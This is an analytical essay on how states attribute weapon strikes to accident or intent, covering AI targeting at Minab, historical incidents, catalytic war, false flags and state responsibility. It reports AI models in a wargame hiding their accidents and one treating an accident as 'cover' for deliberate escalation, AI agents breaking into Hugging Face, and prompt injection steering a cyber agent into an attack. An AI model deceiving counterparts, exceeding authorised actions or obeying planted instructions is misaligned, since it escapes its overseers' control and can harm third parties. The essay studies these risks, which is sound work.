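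Unnamed officials have given differing accounts. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human error, not AI, telling the news site Semafor that people had overlooked clear signs of a school, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished investigation found flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and an overreliance on AI.

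These accounts may be compatible, because relying too much on a machine is a human error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. A database entry about ten years out of date could have misled a human planner too. AI may have sped up the process, leaving people less time to notice the wall. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether software selected the school, ranked it among other targets or merely passed on the old entry.

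Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that responsibility lies with the institution. Iran's government goes further and treats the use of AI as making the offence worse. State media call the strike on the Minab school a massacre, as in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). In November Iran's UN ambassador condemned the "weaponization of AI" as an instrument of aggression, O'Connor reports. If a state blames its software, the victim may therefore take this as an admission of a second offence.

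### What made a claim believable

None of the five victims publicly accepted that the attack on it was an innocent mistake, but their later actions were usually much milder than their statements.

| Case | First account | Later account | Victim's verdict | Victim's response | Payment or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The ship shot down an F-14, then an airliner that behaved like one | The crew misread a normal flight | Deliberate | Lawsuit, no open retaliation | $61.8 million for Iranian victims; nobody punished |
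| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Wrong building, old map | Poor method of locating the target, outdated lists | Unconvincing | Talks suspended, then resumed | $32.5 million; one officer dismissed, six reprimanded |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Technical malfunction, admitted after two days | Officers broke procedure | Unsatisfactory | Protest and a demand for a joint inquiry | Three officers dismissed; no compensation announced |
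| Drones over Poland, 2025 | No plan to hit Poland; Belarus blamed jamming | Essentially unchanged | Deliberate | Some drones shot down, NATO consultations | None announced |
| Minab, 2026 | Iran did it | Nobody did it on purpose | A massacre | War already under way | Findings unpublished in late November 2026 |

Speed helped less than accuracy. The United States spoke within hours about Iran Air 655 but got the most important facts wrong, which gave Iran good reason to doubt the corrections too. India took two days and also had to change its explanation. If a state immediately admits the weapon was its own and says it does not yet know why it was fired, it has less to correct later. If India had done that over the hotline, Pakistan could not have asked why it heard nothing, though it might still have doubted India's explanation of the cause.

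Pickering's explanation of the embassy bombing, given in Beijing, disclosed the most, but China rejected it. The Chinese had difficulty checking the details because the Americans held all the evidence. The embarrassing details didn't make the explanation more credible, because a state that had deliberately bombed an embassy would gladly admit to incompetence instead. Iran had better evidence in the *Vincennes*'s recordings because they contradicted American leaders' earlier public statements. The recordings showed that the airliner had done nothing threatening, but they couldn't show what the ship's crew believed.

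A refusal to disclose can also mislead, as it may have after the Minab strike. If Bloomberg's report is right, the Pentagon's findings support the claim that the strike was an error, and publishing them would help the United States answer the charge that it killed children on purpose. Hegseth's advisers held them back anyway, apparently with an election in mind. A government may withhold evidence that would help it abroad because publishing it would be embarrassing at home, so B should not read too much into A's silence.

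#### Apologies, payments and punishments

Economists treat gestures like these as signals. Suppose being believed is worth *b* to a state. A gesture can separate the innocent from the guilty if an innocent state would lose less than *b* by making it and a guilty state would lose more. Compensation usually fails this test because both would pay the same amount. The payments for the embassy came to $32.5 million, while the B-2 that bombed it had cost about $2 billion to develop and build. A state that wanted to destroy the embassy could easily have afforded the payments. Compensation may still matter to the victims' families and help governments settle a dispute.

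An apology can be politically damaging, as Bush evidently thought in 1988, but it hurts a guilty government about as much as an innocent one unless the truth later comes out. A public inquiry is better evidence that an attack was a mistake, since a guilty state has more to fear from what witnesses might say. The inquiry loses much of its value if the state chooses the investigators and controls what they publish. The accused state did not let the victim take part in its inquiry in any of the five cases.

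Punishing officers comes closest to a useful signal that an attack was a mistake. If a government ordered the attack, dismissing the people who carried it out gives them a motive to reveal the order. India dismissed officers, and the one who went to court disputed only his share of the blame. The CIA's dismissal of one officer was also some evidence, but weaker, because he was not in a position to know everything his superiors had intended. The US Navy sent the opposite signal by giving the *Vincennes*'s captain a medal, even if it meant only to honour his whole period in command.

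#### Numbers, past conduct and the wish to avoid war

The **number of weapons** supported Russia's accusers and also helped India's claim of a mistake. Inferring intent from a large number works best when each weapon can go wrong only by itself. In the strait, all twelve drones ran the same software, so one corrupted map file could have sent them all to the radar station. B should therefore give their number much less weight than Poland gave to its count of 19, unless it learns that the drones navigated independently.

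**Earlier conduct** can support either conclusion. Crootof recalls that the United States called its 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan a "tragic incident" and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians a "tragic mistake". This record makes it more likely that Minab was also an error, but it makes that explanation less persuasive to a victim, who may reasonably ask why the errors continue. Similarly, if A's drones had a history of faults, B would have more reason to believe that they malfunctioned, but also a stronger case that A should have grounded them.

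Relations between the two states probably mattered more than any single gesture. Iran in 1988 and China in 1999 already suspected American motives, and governments tend to assume a rival's mistakes are deliberate. The United States had itself condemned the Soviet Union for destroying Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, and gave little weight to claims that it was a mistake. The State Department, which had no quarrel with India, accepted its account almost at once. Pakistan did not, though it had much the same public information.

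The victim's **wish to avoid war** explains the mild responses better than belief does. China complained for a year but still wanted to trade. Pakistan had no reason to risk a nuclear war over an unarmed missile, and Poland needed allies who disagreed about what Russia had intended. A government that wants to avoid war can use a claim of error to hold back without seeming weak, even if it doubts the claim. The Minab case doesn't test this explanation, because the two countries were already at war.

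The five cases chosen here cannot show how often claims of error are true, because they are well known for having been disputed. A border guard's stray shot that both sides settled by telephone leaves little trace. The cases also cannot separate the effects of the six possible influences, because several changed together from case to case. Nobody can measure how often false claims succeed, because a successful one would be recorded as an accident.

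The accused state had nuclear weapons in every case, so the victim had a strong reason for restraint whatever it believed. If the accused state has none and the victim does, the victim may feel much freer to act on its suspicions than Iran, China, Pakistan or Poland did.

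## Why do governments tend to see a plan behind a rival's actions?

Iran in 1988 and China in 1999 both rejected American claims of error because they could not believe that such an advanced military had made such a bad mistake. The American political scientist Robert Jervis had already proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that governments tend to see other states' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. He developed the idea in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). If he was right, B's leaders will be inclined to think that someone ordered the drone strike, even if nobody did.

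### What outsiders cannot see

Jervis's main reason is that a government can see what its rival did but not the internal process that led to it. B sees twelve drones and a burning radar station, but not the two offices in A's navy that each thought the other had checked the map file. B's officials will therefore look for a purpose that makes sense of the act. Jervis noted that officials explain other governments this way even though they know such an explanation would not fit their own. A minister in B may have to settle a quarrel between two of her own departments and still assume that A's navy and defence ministry act as one.

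People are also reluctant to leave an event unexplained. According to Jervis, decision makers hesitate to admit that an incident doesn't fit their theories, so they fit too many events into one pattern. A plan would explain the strike along with A's naval exercise last month and its president's latest speech, whereas a corrupted map file would explain only the strike. Jervis adds that a government harmed by an act tends to believe that the act's purpose was to harm it.

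The accused state can unintentionally make matters worse. Jervis thought that governments that are not hiding their intentions tend to assume others perceive those intentions accurately. If the accused state's leaders know they gave no order, they may not realise how much evidence the other state needs.

His example of disobedient agents resembles the problem of AI. In the late 1880s the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own people were following instructions and that the other side's people were carrying out official policy. A's ministry could wrongly assume that its drones had kept to their rules, and accuse B of provoking them.

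Jervis called his claims hypotheses, and he supported this one with historical examples and comparisons. In labour disputes, for instance, each side may wrongly think the other takes its orders from headquarters. Such examples show that the error happens, but they cannot show how often governments imagine a plan compared with how often they miss a real one.

### Experiments on reading acts as intended

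In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) tested whether individuals have a similar habit of judging actions to be intentional by default. Participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether each was better interpreted as describing something done on purpose or by accident. The half who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of the actions to be intentional. The result suggests that people assume intent first and need time to consider an accident.

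In another of the three studies, Rosset gave participants 12 sentences. One group judged whether each action was intentional, and the other whether it was pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional actions. This would make sense if recognising an accident takes extra thought, since people tend to remember what they had to think about.

Shortcogs, a website about cognitive biases, describes a 2010 experiment by Bègue and colleagues in which people who had drunk alcohol also saw too much intent in ambiguous acts. But Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow argued in 2012 that people are no more likely to see an act as intentional than as unintentional.

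In these experiments, individuals judged short sentences with nothing at stake, whereas B's government has analysts, arguments between departments and perhaps weeks to decide. Jervis himself warned that psychological findings should be applied to organisations only with great care. If the tendency grows stronger with haste, it should be strongest on the first night and weaken as the investigation goes on.

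However, first impressions can be hard to change. Jervis cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people some playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. The experimenters found that once something had partly confirmed a first guess, hardly anything would change it. B's leaders could decide within hours that the attack was ordered, and then read each new piece of evidence as support for that view.

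### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

In 1983 two governments each took the other's mistake for a deliberate plan. On 1 September a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Soviet territory, first over the Kamchatka peninsula and then over Sakhalin island. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. An American reconnaissance plane had been flying near Kamchatka earlier that night, and Soviet air-defence commanders assumed the intruder was also spying.

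President Reagan called the attack a massacre and a crime against humanity. He said the pilot could not have mistaken the plane for anything other than a civilian airliner. By October, *The New York Times* was reporting that American intelligence experts thought the Soviets had not realised it was one.

The Soviet government did not at first admit to shooting the plane down. It then claimed that the United States had deliberately sent the airliner to spy. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, made this claim at a press conference on 9 September. Soviet officials could not believe that a modern jet with three navigation computers had strayed so far off course without its crew noticing.

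The crew almost certainly had not noticed the error. The Soviet Union had secretly recovered the flight recorders, and Russia released the recordings only after the Soviet collapse. In 1993 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, used them to conclude that the autopilot had held a constant compass heading for more than five hours without the crew noticing. It also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was a spy plane and had not tried hard enough to identify it.

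The shooting was still an ordered attack, but officers in the Soviet Far East gave the order and the leadership in Moscow heard about it afterwards. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, privately cursed his generals for the blunder. Andropov publicly blamed American intelligence. A government that defends its military in public like this hides its own confusion from its rival, which then has good reason to think that the act was policy.

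The two accusations do not prove that both governments misperceived the facts. Each could embarrass the other by accusing it of a plot, and leaders may make public claims that they do not fully believe. The American charge was also partly right. The Soviet pilot, Gennady Osipovich, said years later that he had seen two rows of windows and known that the plane was a civilian type, but had not concluded that it was carrying passengers, since a spy agency could also use a civilian plane.

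### Simulated accidents and shot-down drones

In a simulation, unlike a real crisis, the researcher knows which acts were accidents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each turn, both sides declared an intended move and then chose their actual move, which could differ. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

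Whenever a model chose a move at the nuclear level, even just a threat, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a move one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on the model's estimate of how likely a miscalculation was. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one, while its opponent saw only the harsher move.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The prompts invited the models to consider disclosing accidents in their public statements, but none did. Payne reports that the opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

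He supports the finding with two quotations but does not count how often the opponents considered an accident. The models were also trained on human writing, much of it about the Cold War, so they may have picked up human habits of suspicion. The clearest result is that nobody who had an accident admitted it, so the opponents never had to decide whether to believe an admission.

A misreading does the most damage if it leads to retaliation, and whether it does may depend on what the victim has lost. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave seven teams of people with military experience, 28 players in all, half an hour to plan an American response after Katunia, an invented country, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams heard that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, and three that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died.

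None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-plane teams did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes in either scenario, the chance of all three being given the crewed plane was 1 in 35. In a survey experiment, 158 US military officers also favoured harsher responses to the loss of a crewed plane than to the loss of a drone, even when rescuers had saved the pilot.

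Lin-Greenberg did not vary whether Katunia's leaders had ordered the shootdown, so his games do not show how players would treat a claim of error. The games do suggest that the deaths of the four technicians will matter a great deal in B. One officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "If they shot down our service members, we retaliate." B's leaders may feel the same about their technicians, although A had nobody aboard the drones.

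### When suspicion is reasonable

Armed forces are built to act on orders. They lock up their weapons, train crews to wait for permission and punish people who fire without it. A government that sees a rival's weapon hit its territory therefore has good reason to suspect that someone ordered the strike, and may do so without any psychological bias.

Jervis largely accepted this. He thought it logical for someone who believes a state is aggressive to distrust its moves. He also pointed out that Winston Churchill, though right about Hitler, was no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain. Both men fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into their existing beliefs.

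A government can reasonably treat an attack as deliberate even when an order is unlikely, because one mistake may do much more harm than the other. Suppose that *p* is the probability that A ordered the attack, *L* is the loss to B from treating an ordered attack as an accident, and *M* is the loss from treating an accident as an ordered attack. Treating the attack as ordered leads to a smaller loss on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, which means that *p* must exceed *M* ÷ (*L* + *M*). If *L* is four times *M*, B should act on its suspicion whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. If *M* is four times *L*, as it might be when retaliation could start a nuclear war, *p* has to be above 80 per cent. Jervis argued that an unnecessary arms race may seem less harmful to leaders than trusting an enemy, which corresponds to the case where *L* is larger.

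Payne's games also provide some evidence that suspicion is justified. His percentages imply that the models' moves went well beyond their declared intentions roughly 105 times. Even if that figure includes all 46 accidents, more than half of these moves were deliberate, so an opponent that always assumed intent would have been right more often than not. Mistaking a deliberate move for an accident could also be dangerous. In one game, GPT-5.2 raised the possibility that Claude could not "reliably control their own escalation pathway", but Claude was exceeding its declared intentions on purpose, and GPT-5.2 lost decisively.

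Governments that suspect a plan often hold back anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without authorisation from Moscow. President Kennedy and his advisers took the attack for a Soviet escalation but did not retaliate. Lin-Greenberg uses the case in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) to argue that truly inadvertent wars are rare. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) go further, arguing that a military mishap can serve as a pretext for war but does not cause one.

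This record is reassuring about war, but less so about smaller acts of retaliation. It also comes from a period when people usually had hours or days to think after an accident. If B has also handed its air defences and counterattacks to software, its leaders may have less opportunity to hold back.

Some governments play down hostile acts that their rivals intended. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump suggested that a general or someone else in Iran had made a mistake, while Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the shootdown a clear message to the United States. Trump may have wanted a reason not to bomb Iran.

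### Would knowing about rogue AI help?

AI complicates Jervis's argument because software can coordinate an attack that no official planned, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. The twelve drones in the strait may have coordinated their approach in the same way. B would be right to see a plan, but software could have produced it. Good coordination is much weaker evidence of a human commander when the weapons can organise themselves.

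Officials who know this should be slower to assume an order. Jervis thought decision makers who can imagine several intentions behind an act are less likely to settle on one too early. He also cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw violence in ambiguous pictures more readily than beginners did, presumably because their training had made violence familiar. Experience with AI accidents might similarly help B's analysts recognise one, though it might also lead them to mistake an ordered act for an accident.

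Research on public opinion offers only indirect evidence. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on how error-prone people believe them to be compared with weapons that humans operate. So people can take machine error into account when they judge a type of weapon, but they may be less willing to do so after a rival's weapon has killed their compatriots. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studied how people in Britain and the United States assign causes when an AI is involved, but left government organisations to future research.

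The same knowledge would give a guilty state a better excuse. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that its opponent did not know Claude's last escalation had been an accident, and that this might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. A could do the reverse and pass off a deliberate strike as another AI accident. The excuse would sound more plausible the more incidents the public had heard of, and B's leaders would know that.

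Knowing that AI systems can go wrong also does little to correct the ignorance Jervis described. B's officials may know from experience how often their own drones go wrong and still assume that A's navy has its software under control. They would need to know about A's own failures, which A has military reasons to keep secret. If A had told B about smaller faults before the strike, B would at least have known that A's drones did not always do what A's officers wanted.

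## Could a third party make its attack look like a rival's rogue AI?

If B's leaders readily attribute a drone strike to A, a third state may be tempted to stage one. State C might want A and B to fight, or want to destroy B's radar without being blamed. Strategists have discussed such plots since the 1950s under the name "catalytic war". The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances and is left unchanged.

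### Catalytic war from Kahn to Johnson

In an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war might start, roughly in order of probability, with accidents first and catalytic war last. In the usual version of catalytic war, a country that ranks third, fourth or fifth in the world arranges for the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn found it hard to believe that any government would take such a risk. He also expected the United States and the Soviet Union to build slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them", which would make it much harder for an outsider to start a war between them.

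He took a second version more seriously, in which a desperate country sees a wider war as its only way out. His example was India losing a war against China and trying any available method to make the United States attack China. A country could try this without disguising its role. The political scientist Vipin Narang later described a similar strategy in apartheid South Africa, which planned to reveal its few nuclear weapons in an emergency so that Western governments would intervene.

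Kobe's version of catalytic war, set out in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962), depends on disguise. As Johnson (2021) summarises it in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, a third party attacks a nuclear power, the victim blames its nuclear-armed rival, and the two retaliate against each other. Sceptics replied that any possible gain was too small to justify the risk, because a superpower that discovered the plot would almost certainly destroy the plotter's leadership.

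Johnson thinks new technology weakens this reply. A plotter without a nuclear weapon might now be able to use cyberattacks, drones or faked videos to convince one nuclear power that another has attacked or is about to. Terrorists may also care less than a government would about being discovered. In one of his four fictional scenarios, a hidden group makes each of two rivals think the other is attacking it.

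These scenarios assume that the two rivals are already in a crisis, that they lack important information, and that the technology exists or soon will. They show how a plot could work but not how likely one is. Johnson notes in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. In another article published there, he calls the discussion of AI and deterrence largely theoretical and speculative.

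To start a war across the strait, C would need access to A's drones, or to good copies of them, and evidence that points to A and survives examination, at least for a while. B would have to react before it finished checking, and A and B would have to be ready to believe the worst of each other. Johnson expects the last two conditions to occur together, because leaders who assume the worst in a crisis are less likely to check an attribution carefully.

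### Imitation and downloadable models

C's simplest method is to imitate A's system. C could build copies of A's drones or, in a cyberattack, copy A's code and working habits. It could also use the same AI model as A.

If only A's navy has a particular model, signs of that model in an attack are strong evidence against A. But anyone can run a downloadable model, as Hugging Face did with the Chinese GLM-5.2. Signs of GLM-5.2 in a stranger's network would therefore be very weak evidence that China was involved.

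Some invented figures show how much the evidence can weaken. Suppose A uses one AI model in 90 per cent of its cyberattacks, and B finds signs of that model in its network. If the model is secret and only 1 per cent of attacks by others involve a stolen copy, the discovery multiplies the odds that A was responsible by 90. If A has published the model and 30 per cent of other attacks now involve it, the factor falls to 3. If B's only other suspect is C, and C is trying to frame A, C will almost certainly have chosen the model A usually uses, so the factor is about 0.9 and the discovery is useless as evidence against A.

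A modified model is better evidence. If A trained a public model further on its own data, its weights (the numbers that make up the model) would differ from the published ones. B could compare the weights in a recovered drone with the public version and with any copy that A supplied. C could not produce the same weights without stealing them from A. Still, even a perfect match would show only which model was on the drone, not who loaded it.

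### The forged clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer hit the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Talos, Cisco's security research group, says that the Games' website reportedly went down, so people could not print their tickets, and that reporters at the ceremony lost their wifi. North Korea was an obvious suspect, although it had sent athletes to the Games.

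Two features of the code seemed to confirm the suspicion, but Talos pointed out that descriptions of both were already public, so anyone could have copied them. Like malware from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, the code wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. It also looked for a file with a name similar to those in an earlier Lazarus attack.

Other clues pointed to different attackers. Another security company found that 18.5 per cent of the code matched a Chinese group's password-stealing tool, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. The malware also spread through networks in some of the same ways as NotPetya. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that this mixture of clues might itself indicate a false flag.

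Researchers at Kaspersky, a Moscow security company, proved the forgery. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden list, called a Rich header, in each program they build. It records the tools used and the number of parts that went into the program. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one from Lazarus. But Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains that this header fitted a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from 1998, while the code contained a start-up routine from the 2010 version. The attackers must have copied it from a Lazarus file.

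They also left what appears to be a genuine header on another version of the malware, which someone in France uploaded to a virus-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its timestamp suggests that the attackers built that version less than two hours after wiping computers at hotels in Pyeongchang. They probably forgot to forge the header in their hurry. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) adds that the malware used the password "123", whereas the North Korean attacks had always used passwords of more than 30 characters.

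Kaspersky's researchers noticed the matching header on 13 February but did not blame Lazarus, because the match seemed "too good to be true". In early March, about four weeks after the attack, they published proof that the header had been planted. This meant the header was not evidence against North Korea, but it did not establish who had planted it.

Governments had other evidence. On 24 February *The Washington Post* had reported that US intelligence blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced charges more than two and a half years after the attack. It accused two of the six officers of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer, and linked the attack to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian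 cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) said that the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

The GRU may not have needed to convince other intelligence services. According to The Cipher Brief, a false flag can work by making the public doubt any attribution, which weakens a government's will to respond. Talos adds that a guilty state can quote mistaken researchers when it denies the charge. C could similarly benefit from a forgery that B's experts detected, if B's allies doubted those experts' findings.

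The case is encouraging for a victim that can wait, since analysts suspected a trick within days. But nobody had died, and South Korea was under little pressure to retaliate. One exposed forgery is also little evidence of how often forgeries succeed.

### Turla's use of Iranian hackers' systems

C could also take over a system that A owns. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency reported that Turla, a Russian spying group, had been doing this to Iranian hackers. Turla had broken into the Iranians' servers, stolen tools and information, and used them to spy on victims in at least 20 countries. The Iranians almost certainly did not know that Turla was doing this.

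An investigator could have correctly traced one of these intrusions to an Iranian server without realizing that Turla was using it. But the agencies found that some of the malware had been installed from addresses linked to Iran and later operated from Turla's servers. Turla had also scanned networks for the Iranians' backdoors, which the people who installed them would not have needed to do. Turla may have cared more about convenience than disguise, since the Iranians had already done much of the work of breaking in. The agencies' report concerned espionage, not an attempt to start a war.

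If C hijacked A's drones, B could no longer rely on one of its best checks, counting A's fleet, because the drones would be missing whether A or C had sent them. B would do better to trace the commands. B's radio receivers might have recorded a control signal from an empty stretch of sea, or A's logs might contain an order that none of A's officers had sent. But if C had altered the drones' target list before they took off, there might be no suspicious signal to record.

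The owner and the hijacker may also disagree about what happened. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone and said its forces had taken control of it and brought it down. US officials blamed a malfunction. Each government had reason to prefer its own account, because a hijacking would have made Iran look capable and embarrassed the United States.

### False information and diverted drones

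C could deceive A's drones without taking control of them. If the drones are allowed to strike any radar that is guiding a missile towards them, C could wait until they were near B's station and transmit a fake missile-guidance radar signal. The drones would attack, and A's engineers would find neither an intruder nor a fault.

C could also mislead one of A's cyber agents into attacking B by planting instructions on a web page or in a document that the agent reads. The agent may treat the instructions as part of its task, a weakness that security researchers call prompt injection. In the AISI incident, agents found and used what earlier agents had left in public, and a hostile stranger could leave text for them too. A's log might preserve the planted text, but A would have to recognise it among everything else the agent had read.

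People can fall for planted information as well. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the exchange did not escalate. Johnson also mentions fake alerts in South Korea in 2017 that told American military personnel to leave the country. If they had left, North Korea might have taken the evacuation as a sign that war was coming.

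Armed forces already divert each other's drones. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate, while spoofing replaces them with false ones and can steer the drone. In 2024 Ukraine was spoofing Russian attack drones, and many ended up in Belarus, Russia's ally. In August 2025 a drone came down in a field in Tartu County, Estonia. Estonia's Internal Security Service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that had been heading for a target in Russia when Russian jamming threw it off course.

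There was no sign that Russia had aimed the drone at Estonia, and jamming is a normal defence against an incoming attack. The case still shows that one state can send another's weapon into a third country without touching it. Estonia did not treat the crash as a Ukrainian attack, because the two countries were on good terms and Ukraine had no reason to bomb an Estonian field. B would be much less willing to accept that somebody had diverted A's drones.

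Spoofing usually affects other vessels and aircraft in the area too. B could ask the captains of merchant ships and airliners whether their satellite navigation showed false positions that night. B would find their records more persuasive than A's, since the captains had no part in the dispute.

### Why a forger might choose a rogue AI

To make the strike look as if A had ordered it, C would have to supply a motive and perhaps signs of preparation, such as messages between A's commanders. These are hard to fake, especially if B has been listening to A for years. C can leave them out if it makes the strike look like the work of a rogue AI, which would produce none of them.

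The disguise also makes C's mistakes less suspicious. AI agents have already picked strange targets, as at Hugging Face, and left conspicuous traces. If C hits a pointless target or leaves a tool behind, B's investigators may attribute the mistake to an AI's odd behaviour. They would examine the same mistake more closely if a human seemed to be in command.

A may be unable to contradict the story. OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A's navy could be just as uncertain soon after the strike, particularly if its drones had gone wrong before, and a ministry that responded too hastily might apologize for an attack A had nothing to do with.

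If B believes that a rogue AI attacked it, however, B may decide not to retaliate, so the disguise is a poor way for C to start a war. It works better for a smaller aim, such as destroying the radar without blame or making A ground its patrols. C might still get its war if B concluded that A had ordered the strike and was using its software as an excuse. C would then gain from either of B's likely mistakes, blaming a rogue AI or blaming A, and would lose only if B looked for a third party.

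### Exposure and the accused state's help

A small accident can expose an attack staged to look like someone else's, as happened in Egypt in 1954. That summer, Israeli military intelligence had a group of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs in American libraries and other public places there, expecting others to blame Egyptians. It hoped the disorder would persuade Britain to keep its troops at the Suez Canal. One bomb caught fire early in a man's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria, and the police soon arrested the rest of the group. Egypt hanged two of them, and Israel's defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, resigned.

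A single wrong detail may be enough to expose a forgery. If B makes ten independent checks and each has a 20 per cent chance of revealing the forgery, C escapes detection with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If B stops after three checks, C's chance is about 51 per cent. C's chance also rises if one theft from A lets it pass several checks at once.

Once B knows that the evidence is forged, it may have few other suspects. Not many states could copy a modern naval drone or break into A's control system, and fewer still would gain from the strike. The list of suspects is longer for cyberattacks that use downloadable models. The likely punishment also varies with the damage. The six Russian officers accused in 2020 were safe as long as they stayed in Russia, but a state that had tricked two neighbours into a war could expect both to retaliate.

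An innocent A has good reason to help B, and what it would have to share depends on what C did.

| C's method | What A could show B | What A would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | That all its drones are present | The size and condition of its fleet |
| Takeover | Commands that none of its officers sent | That outsiders can seize its drones, and perhaps how |
| False information | What the drones' sensors recorded, and the rules they followed | How an enemy could deceive or avoid them |

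A would lose fairly little by opening a hangar. But explaining how its drones choose targets could help B defeat them in a later war, so A might prefer to accept blame for a malfunction. It could instead let a state that both sides trust examine the records. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a state implicated by false images reassures its rival through private or formal diplomatic channels. If B doubts A's word, A would also need to offer evidence quickly, because a reputation for faulty drones would tempt others to disguise their own attacks as A's.

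All of this takes time, which is why Kahn wanted governments to "make waiting safe". He imagined an American submarine accidentally firing missiles at the United States. The Soviet Union, though innocent, might attack if it feared that the Americans would not wait to find out what had happened. Kahn recommended better communication between the two governments and measures that each could take alone. B could, for instance, keep mobile radars in reserve so that losing one station would not leave it blind while it checked whose drones they were.

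## When does international law hold a state responsible for what its AI did?

Suppose B is sure that the drones came from A's navy but cannot tell whether anyone ordered the strike. B can probably still claim compensation, but its right to strike back is much less certain and may depend on whether A meant to attack.

Lawyers rely on the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) for the general rules on when a state is responsible for breaking international law, because no treaty contains them. The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles do not bind states directly, but courts accept many of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

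### A breach of an obligation

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The commission left out any general requirement of intent or damage, although a particular obligation may include one. Genocide, for instance, requires intent to destroy a group, but a state can violate its neighbour's sovereignty without meaning to.

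B's simplest claim is that A violated its sovereignty, because A's drones entered B's territory without permission in peacetime and destroyed a building there. B could also invoke Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits force against another state. Lawyers disagree about whether that ban covers force that nobody intended, so B should not rely on it alone.

In a war, the radar station would have been a lawful target, and the legal argument would be about civilians. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a base whose automated defences mistake villagers, fleeing at night with machetes, for attackers. In one version, human sentries confirm the threat and a commander authorises fire. Pacholska thinks that an honest and reasonable mistake like this does not breach the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. She cites the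 official positions of states including the United States and Israel, and a 2005 award in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission looked for an intention to target civilians. In the other version, the system fires without a human check, and she finds a breach because the army had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

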